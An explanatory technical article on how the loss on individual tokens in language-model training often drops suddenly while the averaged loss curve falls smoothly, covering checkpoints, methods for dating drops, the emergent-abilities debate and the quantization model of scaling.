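# Sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens that the average training curve hides

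## Loss on one token, average loss and training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Training adjusts its parameters (internal numbers, often billions of them) so that real text gets a higher probability. Engineers track training by plotting the loss, or prediction error, averaged over a corpus. For most of training, this average falls smoothly. The loss on one word in one sentence can instead stay almost flat for thousands of steps, then drop sharply within a short window. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) drew attention to this difference in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argued in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that abrupt drops happen throughout training and that averaging hides most of them.

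### Predicting one token

Models work on tokens rather than words. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. (The vocabulary in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, has 50,257.)

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every vocabulary entry coming next. The correct answer is the token that follows in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and one stretch of text supplies many training examples. Pythia, for example, is a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate states are public. Each of its training sequences holds 2,049 tokens, which gives 2,048 predictions, because the targets are the inputs shifted by one place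 (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, *PolyPythias*, 2025). Each prediction in a sequence uses slightly more context than the last. Such models are called *causal*, or autoregressive, because the prediction at any position depends only on the tokens to its left.

*Masked* models are trained on a different task, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. A special mask symbol replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaces another 10%, and the last 10% stay as they are. Some chosen tokens are left unmasked because the mask symbol never appears when the model is later used. Only the chosen positions count towards the loss. In "The keys to the ___ are on the table", a causal model predicts the missing word from the four words before it,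 while a masked model can also use "are on the table".

The last step of the computation is the same for both kinds. At the position in question the network produces a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and every vocabulary entry $v$ has its own list of learned numbers, $w_v$. Their dot product $z_v = h \cdot w_v$ is that entry's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

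$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Write $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the token that really occurs. The per-token loss is

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

and its unit is the nat, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Suppose that early in training a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01. The loss is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats. Later the same model gives the same token a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The fall of about 3.9 nats is just $\ln 50$, because the probability rose fiftyfold. For scale: a model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of 0 on it, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 entries would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

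The drop in loss depends only on the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.005 is also fiftyfold and lowers the loss by the same 3.9 nats, although the model still gives the right token only one chance in two hundred. A rise from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.68 nats. The size of a drop in loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has started getting the token right.

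A drop in the loss on one token can also have several causes. The softmax denominator includes every rival token's score, so the loss can fall because the rivals' scores go down, even if the token's own score stays the same. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's logit may change between two points in training because the hidden state changed, because the token's own vector $w_v$ changed, or because both changed, and that the logit alone is not enough to tell which. Dating a piece of learning by a fall in loss therefore leaves its cause ambiguous.

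(Some papers use logarithms to base 2, which give bits, and call the quantity surprisal. Chang and colleagues do. A loss of 4.61 nats is a surprisal of 6.64 bits.)

### Averages, and the text behind them

The average loss over a set of $N$ tokens is the plain mean of their per-token losses:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

The average loss is also called the aggregate loss in papers, and it is nearly always what people mean by "the loss" of a model when they don't explain further. Every token has the same weight, $1/N$, so in a set of a million tokens, the 3.9-nat fall in the example above would lower the average by about 0.000004 nats.

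"Average loss" can mean two different things, and the difference matters a lot here. One is the average loss on the current training batch. A Pythia batch has 1,024 sequences, or about 2.1 million predictions, and a full run has 143,000 batches, with one update of the parameters (one training step) after each. The training program has to compute this loss anyway to update the parameters, so recording it takes no extra computation. But every batch contains different text, so some of the variation from one step to the next comes from chance differences in how hard the batches are, rather than from learning.

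Batch losses are also nearly useless for following a single token. Pythia's 143,000 batches contain roughly 300 billion tokens, about the size of its whole dataset, so a typical passage appears only about once. Some other runs repeat their data; those of Chang and colleagues made more than six passes over 5.1 billion tokens. But a lower loss when a passage is repeated may only mean that the model has memorised it.

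The other average is the loss on a fixed evaluation set. Researchers keep some text out of training and repeatedly score the model on it without updating the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens as a test set. Since the text stays the same, any change in the loss must come from changes in the model.

A fixed set lets researchers follow a *token instance* throughout training. A token instance is one token at one place in one text, together with its context. "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and "Paris" after "My cousin has just moved to" are the same token but two token instances, and there is no reason to expect a model to improve on both at the same time. Chang and colleagues call these "tokens in context", while Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call them contextualized token instances in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise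 Token Learning*. As a compromise, some studies average over all occurrences of a word, which gives a cleaner curve but no longer separates the two instances of "Paris".

In a masked model, a token's context depends on which other words are hidden. *RoBERTa* (2019), which describes a later variant of BERT, reports that the original BERT program chose its masks once, before training, but used duplicated data, so the same sentence could appear with different words hidden. "Paris" is easier to predict in a copy where "France" is visible than in one where it is hidden. To follow a token instance in a masked model, a researcher therefore has to keep both the sentence and the hidden words the same.

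### Checkpoints and the matrix of losses

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. Researchers can load it and score the model as it was at that step on any text, including text that nobody had thought to test during the run. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia family of models, also let researchers link each checkpoint to the exact data the model had received up to then. These checkpoints have remained useful for years. He and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used public checkpoints of Pythia and of a newer model, OLMo-2.

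The spacing of checkpoints limits what anyone can see afterwards. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. A drop that took 50 steps and a drop that took 900 will look the same if both fall between the same two checkpoints. Chang and colleagues instead widened the gaps steadily, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million-step run. This gives finer detail early in training, when a model changes fast, and coarser detail later.

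Scoring every token instance at every checkpoint produces a matrix. Each row is a token instance, each column is a checkpoint, and each cell holds one per-token loss. Here is a tiny one with invented numbers:

| Token instance | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in "at the end of the road" | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "Baker", the second time the name comes up in a story | 4.61 | 4.58 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
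| "violet" in "she chose a violet scarf" | 7.10 | 7.00 | 6.95 | 6.90 |
| Average | 4.30 | 4.16 | 2.83 | 2.76 |

Each row of the matrix is the learning curve of one token instance. The mean of each column is the average loss at that checkpoint, and plotting these means gives the familiar loss curve. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the loss curve as the average of millions of per-token loss curves. The sudden drop on "Baker" is plain in the column means too because the matrix has only three rows, but it would not be with a million.

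The loss matrices in published studies are large. Chang and colleagues scored a million token instances at 222 checkpoints, giving 222 million cells for each training run. Olsson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 examples, of 512 tokens each, through every checkpoint of every model in their study, including 200 checkpoints for each of the smaller models. *Rho-1* (2024) used a smaller set of about 320,000 validation tokens, with a checkpoint after every billion tokens of further training. Wang and colleagues have published a matrix with a million rows so that others can check their curve-fitting on the raw losses.

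A cell records only how much probability the model gave the correct token. It doesn't show which wrong tokens got the rest, or what inside the network produced the prediction. Researchers have to examine the model itself to find that out.

### Attention heads and random seeds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer revises these lists. Most of the network works on each position separately, but attention heads, the part that matters most in what follows, move information between positions.

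An attention head updates a position in two steps. It first computes a weight for every position it has access to; the weights are positive and sum to one. It then takes some information from each of those positions, in proportion to the weights, and adds the total to the current position's numbers. Different sets of parameters determine the weights and the information copied, so researchers can study the two separately. In a causal model, the weight can fall only on the current position and those to its left, while in a masked model it can fall anywhere in the text. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

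Attention heads start from random values, and some specialise during training. In causal models, induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In masked models, some heads attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The best-studied sudden drops in loss involve these two kinds of head.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In a training run, it determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds is the closest the field comes to repeating an experiment. If the loss on a token instance falls at about the same step under several seeds, the timing probably has to do with the text and with how such models learn, but a fall under only one seed may be an accident of that run. Van der Wal and colleagues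 released Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes for such comparisons.

A fixed evaluation set is also necessary here because runs with different seeds train on different sequences. The Pythia software shuffles whole documents before it packs them into sequences, so a new seed changes where the text is cut as well as the order of the sequences. A token with its exact training context in one run may therefore have no counterpart in another, but the evaluation text is the same for all runs.

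### The power-law form of the average curve

Average loss tends to follow a simple formula, a power law with a floor:

$$L(a) = k\,a^{-\alpha} + E$$

Here $a$ is the quantity that grows, which can be the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. For sudden drops during training, it is the number of steps. $E$ is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches, $k$ sets how far above $E$ the curve starts, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly that gap shrinks. Subtracting $E$ and taking logarithms gives $\ln(L - E) = \ln k - \alpha \ln a$, so $L - E$ plotted against $a$ is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

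The loss falls more slowly when the exponent $\alpha$ is small. To halve the gap $L - E$, training has to continue until $a$ is $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as large, which is 4 times for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,024 times for $\alpha = 0.1$.

The floor exists because text is not fully predictable. No amount of training would let a model predict with certainty that the scarf in the table above was violet and not green. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which studies how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, fits the loss with a formula that has a term for model size, a term for data and a constant. It interprets the constant as the entropy of natural text, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. In a single training run the floor is higher, because the model's size is fixed and a limited model has some error left however long it trains.

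Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to training curves only after an initial transient, so the law does not cover the start of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes power laws as local empirical models that hold over a large but finite range, and warns against treating them as universal theorems.

Within its range, though, the formula rules out plateaus followed by sudden drops, because its slope, $-\alpha k\,a^{-\alpha-1}$, is always negative and always getting shallower. But $L$ is the mean of a column in the matrix, so the formula doesn't constrain the shape of any single row.

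## What counts as a sudden drop

The loss on a single token can follow a curve of any shape, so researchers need a rule for finding a sudden drop and dating it. One of the two rules in use is to find the sharpest bend in the curve, and the other is to fit an S-shaped curve and read off its centre, steepness and height. Both rules give a date for every curve, even one without a sudden drop, so a date alone is not evidence of one.

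### The sharpest bend

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how BERT models acquire grammar, date a change by its break point:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \big[f(t+\delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\delta)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the quantity being measured and $\delta$ is a fixed number of steps. (The paper uses $\Delta$ for this number, but below $\Delta$ is the size of a drop.) The first bracket is the change in $f$ over the next $\delta$ steps, and the second is the change over the previous $\delta$. Their difference is largest where a flat curve starts to climb, so for a rising quantity such as accuracy, $t^*$ is when the rise starts.

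For a falling quantity, the same formula finds the end of the change instead of the start. In the invented table above, the loss on the second "Baker" runs 4.61, 4.58, 0.75, 0.69. With $\delta$ = 1,000, the expression is (0.75 − 4.58) − (4.58 − 4.61) = −3.80 at step 2,000 and (0.69 − 0.75) − (0.75 − 4.58) = 3.77 at step 3,000. The maximum is at step 3,000, when the drop is already over. To find the onset at step 2,000, we take the minimum instead.

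The loss on "of" in "at the end of the road" falls gradually: 1.20, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70. The expression is 0.20 at step 2,000 and 0 at step 3,000, so the version with the reversed sign puts the "onset" at step 3,000, where the slope doesn't change. It has to return some point, because every list of numbers has a smallest one. The result is just as meaningless for a power law. Its slope gets shallower throughout, and fastest at the start, so the original formula returns the earliest step it can and the reversed one returns the latest. A break point at the edge of the data is therefore suspect.

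The date also depends on $\delta$. If $\delta$ is much longer than the drop, the reversed formula places the onset roughly $\delta/2$ before the drop's centre. When $\delta$ is 5,000 steps, the error is about 2,500 steps.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Wang and colleagues instead fit a sigmoid to the loss on each token instance. At step $a$,

$$\ell(a) \approx \ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda(a-\tau))\big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

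The fitted loss falls from a plateau at $\ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta$ to one at $\ell_{\text{post}}$, so $\Delta$ is the size of the drop in nats. The learning time $\tau$ is the step at which half the drop has happened, and $\lambda$ is the drop's sharpness. The loss falls fastest at $\tau$, by $\Delta\lambda/4$ nats per step.

A sigmoid never quite reaches its plateaus, so its width needs a convention. The usual one is the time between 10% and 90% of the fall. The share of the fall completed by step $a$ is $\sigma(\lambda(a-\tau))$. Setting this to 0.1 gives $\lambda(a-\tau) = \ln(0.1/0.9) = -\ln 9$, and setting it to 0.9 gives $+\ln 9$. The distance between the two points is

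$$W = \frac{2\ln 9}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.39}{\lambda}$$

A drop that takes 900 steps therefore has a $\lambda$ of about 0.0049 per step. In a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, it would take up 0.6% of training, which most people would call sudden. But neither paper sets a maximum width, and "sudden" only means short compared with something, usually the whole run, so it helps to state the width with its unit. Wang and colleagues report a median $\lambda$ of 0.313 on real text, which makes the median width 14 units of time, but they don't give the unit.

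The two rules also date the same drop differently. On a perfect sigmoid with a small $\delta$, the reversed break-point formula gives $\tau - 1.32/\lambda$, when 21% of the fall has happened. Without the reversal, it gives $\tau + 1.32/\lambda$. The sign mistake therefore moves the date by 60% of the drop's width. That hardly matters for a drop of 900 steps, but it moves the date of a 20,000-step drop by 12,000 steps.

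Wang and colleagues chose the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main drop from a noisy curve, and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. They also let $\Delta$ go negative, because the loss on some tokens rises during training. A sigmoid with a small $\lambda$ will also fit a gentle slope, so to show that a drop was sudden, one would want a short width, a size well above the noise, and a better fit from the sigmoid than from a gradual curve such as a power law.

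A fit also needs data on both sides of the drop. If a token's loss falls before the first checkpoint, only the lower plateau is visible, and many combinations of $\tau$ and $\Delta$ fit it equally well. When Wang and colleagues compared learning times between two runs on synthetic arithmetic, they could use only the 5,955 of 10,000 examples whose drops fell inside the observed range in both runs.

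### When a drop counts as hidden

A hidden drop needs a further condition, because the average loss must show nothing at the time. Kangaslahti and colleagues turn this into a test for a group $G$ of tokens with similar curves. They compute the break point $t^*(x)$ of each token $x$ and call the drop hidden if the mean break point comes after the step $t_{\text{flat}}$ at which the average loss has flattened:

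$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} t^*(x) > t_{\text{flat}}$$

They applied the test to a small model learning to add three-digit numbers over 10,000 steps, with $\delta$ = 100 and $t_{\text{flat}}$ = 1,000. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary per-token losses, no group passed. When they first split each token's loss among directions in weight space, using a method called POLCA, 35.5% of the groups passed. With randomly chosen directions, 3.1% passed, so the test does not pass groups indiscriminately.

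It is still a weak test of suddenness. It uses the break-point formula, which finds a bend in any curve, and the paper prints that formula without the sign change needed for a falling loss. Taken literally, the test would count a drop from step 900 to step 1,050 as hidden, although most of the drop came before the average flattened. Averaging the break points in a group can also mislead. If half the tokens break at step 200 and half at step 2,000, the mean is 1,100 and the group passes, although no token broke at step 1,100 and half of the breaks weren't hidden.

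Choosing $t_{\text{flat}}$ is fairly easy in the addition task, where the average loss reaches a plateau. It takes more judgement on ordinary text, where the average keeps falling roughly as a power law.

### Curves that are hard to classify

**A steep start.** Suppose that the gap between a loss and its floor shrinks as $a^{-0.5}$, where $a$ is the step number, from step 1 to step 10,000. By step 100 the gap is a tenth of its initial size, so 90% of it has gone in the first 1% of training. On an ordinary time axis, the curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same distance, the curve declines steadily, with the gap shrinking to 32% of its previous value per tenfold increase. The curve has no plateau before the fall and no step at which the loss suddenly changes course.

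A logarithmic axis can mislead in the other direction. If a loss falls at a constant rate over 100,000 steps, the first four fifths of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000 cover only the first 10,000 steps, and so only 10% of the fall. The other 90% appears in the last fifth and looks like a sudden late drop. For the same reason, a drop between steps 100,000 and 110,000 looks far sharper on a logarithmic axis than one between steps 100 and 1,000, although it lasts eleven times as long. Every choice of axis affects how sudden a drop looks, but the steps at which the drop begins and ends are the same on all of them.

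**Sparse checkpoints.** When a whole drop falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, a sigmoid with any $\lambda$ above some value will fit. Chen and colleagues fill in missing values from neighbouring checkpoints, which is reasonable, but straight lines between checkpoints can only bend at a checkpoint, so the break point tends to land on one. They had trouble with sparse checkpoints in MultiBERTs, a public set of repeated BERT runs. They could tell that the change in attention had happened within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to tell when.

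The break-point formula amplifies the noise in a single run because it combines three measurements and counts the middle one twice. If each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the result has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}\,s$, or about $2.4s$. Searching for the most extreme value then picks out the largest bend that arises by chance, which is typically around $6s$ across 150 checkpoints of a completely flat curve. For a token with $s = 0.2$ nats, that is an apparent break of over 1 nat. The sigmoid fit is less sensitive to noise because it uses every checkpoint at once, but a single odd value at the end of a run can still look like a very sharp late drop.

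A fall from one plateau to another within 500 steps counts as a sudden drop in that run, even if other seeds show no drop at that step. To check whether the timing depends on the seed, it is better to date the drop in each run and compare the dates than to average the runs first, because three sharp drops at different steps average to three smaller ones. Chen and colleagues compared three seeds this way and found that their breaks came at consistent times.

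A change in the learning rate, the multiplier that controls how far each update moves the parameters, could make gradual learning look sudden. If the updates became longer, the model would change more per step and learn the same thing in fewer steps. Chen and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results. Their learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps and then declined linearly. The breaks came well after the rise had ended, when the schedule had no sudden change that could explain them.

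Other things can lengthen an update, so they also redrew their curves with three different quantities in place of the step count: the weight norm (the overall magnitude of the parameters), the distance of the parameters from their starting values, and the length of the path the parameters had travelled. The breaks were still there on all three axes. They approximated the path length by joining saved checkpoints with straight lines, which misses any detours between checkpoints.

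Those axes deal with updates that get longer, but not with a sudden cut in the learning rate, which often brings a quick fall in loss. A cut makes the updates shorter, so plotting the loss against path length would make the fall look even more abrupt. To check whether the cut caused the drop, researchers can move the cut and see whether the drop moves with it. Chen and colleagues also allow that their breaks might vanish altogether with a better architecture and better optimiser settings.

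### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a more general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported emergent abilities, skills that small models lack and that seem to appear abruptly in larger ones. The three argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a minimal example. A hidden score $z = a \log s + b$ grows slowly with model size $s$, but the benchmark awards 1 if $z$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The reported ability therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when $z$ crosses the threshold, even though $z$ itself grows smoothly.

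Longer answers have the same effect without an explicit threshold. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gives each correct token probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a perfect answer is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, while the loss per token falls gradually from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05 nats.

The objection is about model size, but it applies equally to training time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents it in much its original form, with accuracy jumping while the underlying loss follows a smooth power law. If that loss is averaged over many tokens, the curves for individual tokens need not be smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some jumps could be genuine discontinuities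 rather than artefacts.

The objection applied directly to Chen and colleagues, who had used two thresholded measures. One counted how often an attention head gave its largest weight to the right grammatical partner. The other counted how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Both breaks remained clear when they replaced the first measure with the attention weight itself and the second with $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ and $\bar p$ are the probabilities the model gives to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

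This answers the objection about thresholds, but the original claim, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), covers "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics", and both replacements are nonlinear. The ratio $p/(p+\bar p)$ equals $\sigma(\ln p - \ln \bar p)$, which is a sigmoid. If the log-probability of the good sentence starts far below that of the bad one and gains on it at a constant rate until it is far above, the ratio will stay near 0, climb, and level off near 1. Attention weights come from a softmax and can behave in the same way.

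The per-token loss is safer. Let $g$ be the correct token's score minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_u}$ over all its rivals $u$. The softmax formula then becomes $p = \sigma(g)$, and the loss is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-g})$. The table shows what happens if $g$ rises by 2 at every checkpoint and only one rival matters:

| Lead over rivals, $g$ | Correct token ranked first? | Probability $p$ | Loss in nats |
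|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | no | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| −3 | no | 0.047 | 3.05 |
| −1 | no | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| 1 | yes | 0.731 | 0.31 |
| 3 | yes | 0.953 | 0.05 |
| 5 | yes | 0.993 | 0.01 |

Accuracy jumps and the probability follows an S-curve, but the loss starts falling immediately, by nearly 2 nats per checkpoint. Steady growth in $g$ cannot produce a flat loss followed by a drop. So if the loss on a token stays high and level for thousands of steps and then plunges, $g$ was also level before it started to rise. The lower plateau is less informative, because the loss can't go below zero and flattens once $p$ is close to 1, even if $g$ keeps rising.

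A sudden drop in per-token loss is a real change in the model's output, but it may still depend on something that grew gradually inside the network. Chen and colleagues mention a chess task in which only large models could find a checkmate in one move. Smaller models had already been improving steadily at offering legal moves, and the task's designers suggested that finding checkmates depended on this. A loss measured only on the winning move might not have shown any of this gradual improvement.

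Later work has mostly found that some jumps disappear under continuous measures and others survive. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the debate the same way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It replaced accuracy first with the probability of the correct choice, and then with the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the average training loss fell below a certain level. But both measures are bounded and flatten at their extremes, so the same doubt applies to them as to $p/(p+\bar p)$.

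The most thorough check compares many runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the run had learned to handle the longer numbers. To rule out a threshold effect, they scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous stand-in for "every token right", and the two clusters remained. They then took a language model with about half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. The losses again split into two groups, and a statistical test found that a single-peaked distribution would produce such a split less than once in a thousand times.

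Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jump in a single run can be real even though the probability of a jump changes gradually with model size. With only one seed per size, a lucky run at one size and an unlucky run at the next look like a size threshold. They compared finished models and did not follow individual tokens through training, so their evidence supports sudden drops over time only indirectly.

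## Why many sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve

The average loss over many tokens can fall smoothly even if the loss on each token drops suddenly, as long as the drops come at different times and each one changes the average only slightly.

### A thousand small drops

Suppose an evaluation set is split into a thousand groups, each with 0.1% of the tokens. The loss on each group is constant except for a drop of 2 nats at a single training step. The first group's loss drops at step 1,000 and the last group's at step 1,000,000. The other drops are evenly spaced between them on a logarithmic axis, so each drop comes at a step number about 0.7% higher than the one before.

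Each drop lowers the average by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats. The drops span three tenfold increases in steps, with about 333 drops in each, so the average falls by about 0.67 nats per tenfold increase. With steps on a logarithmic axis, the curve looks like a straight line. The individual drops would be visible under enough magnification, but on a plot 1,000 pixels high each one is a single pixel.

A single drop would not be visible in batch losses either. If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over the 2.1 million tokens in a Pythia batch would vary by about 0.002 nats from batch to batch, even if the tokens were independent. That is as much as a whole group contributes.

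If fifty neighbouring groups drop together, the average falls by 0.1 nats at once. Fifty separate drops would spread that fall over an increase of about 41% in the step count. When the groups drop together, the curve goes flat, falls sharply and goes flat again, which shows up as a bump.

The bump from a cluster of drops is easiest to miss early in training, when everything else is improving quickly too. If the fifty groups take 900 steps to drop, they lower the average by 0.00012 nats per step at their fastest. Around step 2,000, the other groups are already lowering it by 0.00014 nats per step, so the cluster nearly doubles the rate. Around step 100,000, the other groups are lowering it by only 0.000003 nats per step, so the cluster makes the average fall more than forty times as fast.

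### Learning times and the shape of one drop

The same arithmetic works for drops of any shape. The slope of a sigmoid is a hump, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. For token instance $i$, the pulse is centred on the learning time $\tau_i$ and its area is the size of the drop, $\Delta_i$. The rate at which the average falls is the mean of all the pulses:

$$-\frac{dL}{da} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} g_i(a-\tau_i), \qquad g_i(x) = \Delta_i\lambda_i\,\sigma(\lambda_i x)\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i x)\big]$$

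If all the pulses have roughly the same shape $g$, and $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times, this becomes

$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

This operation, a convolution, puts a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds up the copies. The result is a blurred version of $p$, in which gaps and clusters much narrower than one pulse disappear.

When the pulses are short compared with the time over which $p$ changes, the integral reduces to $\bar\Delta\,p(a)$, the mean drop size times the density of learning times at step $a$. In the example above, $p(a) = 1/(a \ln 1000)$ and every drop is 2 nats, so the average falls by $0.29/a$ nats per step, or 0.67 nats per tenfold increase, as before. For the average to follow the power law $k\,a^{-\alpha} + E$ instead, the density of learning times must be proportional to $a^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The example is the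 limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

So a power law in the average loss can come from a power law in the learning times. Wang and colleagues consider two other possible sources, the training process as a whole and power-law curves on the individual tokens, but they favor the learning times based on their measurements on real text.

The formula works only if the pulses have similar shapes on the chosen axis. If a drop at step 100,000 takes ten times as many steps as one at step 10,000, no single $g$ fits both on a linear axis. But the two pulses have the same width on a logarithmic axis, so the formula still works with $\ln a$ in place of $a$.

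A convolution also gives the same result when its two inputs are swapped. Exactly the same average curve can therefore come from short drops scattered widely over training or from a long, gradual decline that is common to all tokens and starts at nearly the same time on each.

### Any decreasing curve is an average of steps

This ambiguity is completely general. Take any curve that decreases continuously from $L_0$ to $E$, however smooth. Give token $i$ of $N$ a loss that stays at $L_0$ until the average curve has completed a fraction $i/N$ of its fall, and then drops to $E$ in one step. At every point in training, the fraction of tokens that have dropped matches the fraction of the fall that the curve has completed, to within $1/N$. In symbols, with $T$ as the step at which a randomly chosen token drops,

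$$L(a) = E + (L_0 - E)\,\Pr(T > a)$$

The right-hand side can reproduce any decreasing curve, because any curve that falls from 1 to 0 gives the probability that an event with some random timing has not yet happened. With a million tokens and a total fall of 8 nats, the staircase stays within 0.000008 nats of the curve.

The same average also results if every token follows the smooth curve itself, with no sudden drops at all. Countless mixtures lie in between. A smooth average therefore fits sudden drops and gradual learning equally well, and no amount of precision in measuring it will decide between them. (Real tokens do not all start and finish at the same two levels, but allowing them different levels only adds more ways to build the same average.)

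If no token's loss rises, the fall in the average loss limits how many tokens can drop suddenly at once. If the average falls by 0.01 nats over some interval, at most 0.5% of the tokens can have dropped by 2 nats in that interval.

### The quantization model

The step-function argument shows that suitable learning times exist, but not why they would follow a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, or quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also suppose that training adds these skills in order of usefulness, and that how often each skill is needed follows a power law.

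Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The fraction of tokens that need skill $j$ is

$$f_j = \frac{j^{-(\kappa+1)}}{\zeta(\kappa+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\kappa+1)$ is the constant that makes the fractions sum to one. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\kappa$, but here $\alpha$ is already the exponent of the loss curve.) Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, which is a strong simplification for real text, and that learning the skill lowers the token's loss from $\ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta$ to $\ell_{\text{post}}$. A model with the first $n$ skills then has the average loss

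$$L_n = \ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta\sum_{j>n} f_j \;\approx\; \ell_{\text{post}} + \frac{\Delta}{\kappa\,\zeta(\kappa+1)}\,n^{-\kappa}$$

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The gap between the loss and its floor therefore shrinks as $n^{-\kappa}$.

To get from skills to training steps, the model needs one more assumption, that the number of steps it takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up. If the most common skill takes $S_1$ steps, skill $n$ takes $S_1 n^{\kappa+1}$. By step $a$ the model has learned $(a/S_1)^{1/(\kappa+1)}$ skills, and substituting this for $n$ gives

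$$L(a) - \ell_{\text{post}} \propto a^{-\kappa/(\kappa+1)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.4$, the exponent is 0.29. The tenth skill takes 25 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth takes about 630 times as long.

A similar argument gives the exponents for model size and amount of data. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its size, and the exponent for model size is $\kappa$. If a model trains repeatedly on a limited dataset and needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for the amount of data is again $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$.

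The drops don't have to be the same size. Michaud and colleagues also work out the case where a model without the skill can only guess a token according to how common it is. The loss before learning is then $-\ln f_j$, so learning a rarer skill produces a bigger drop. In this case the gap has an additional term proportional to $n^{-\kappa}\ln n$, which is close enough to a power law that few plots would show the difference.

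### The sparse-parity test

To test whether the mechanism works in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates the subtask. The subtask determines which three task bits matter, and the network has to report whether their sum is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law above with $\kappa = 0.4$. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common subtask comes up about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

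In networks with one hidden layer trained for 200,000 steps, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss over all of them fell smoothly. So sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve in a network that learns by ordinary training.

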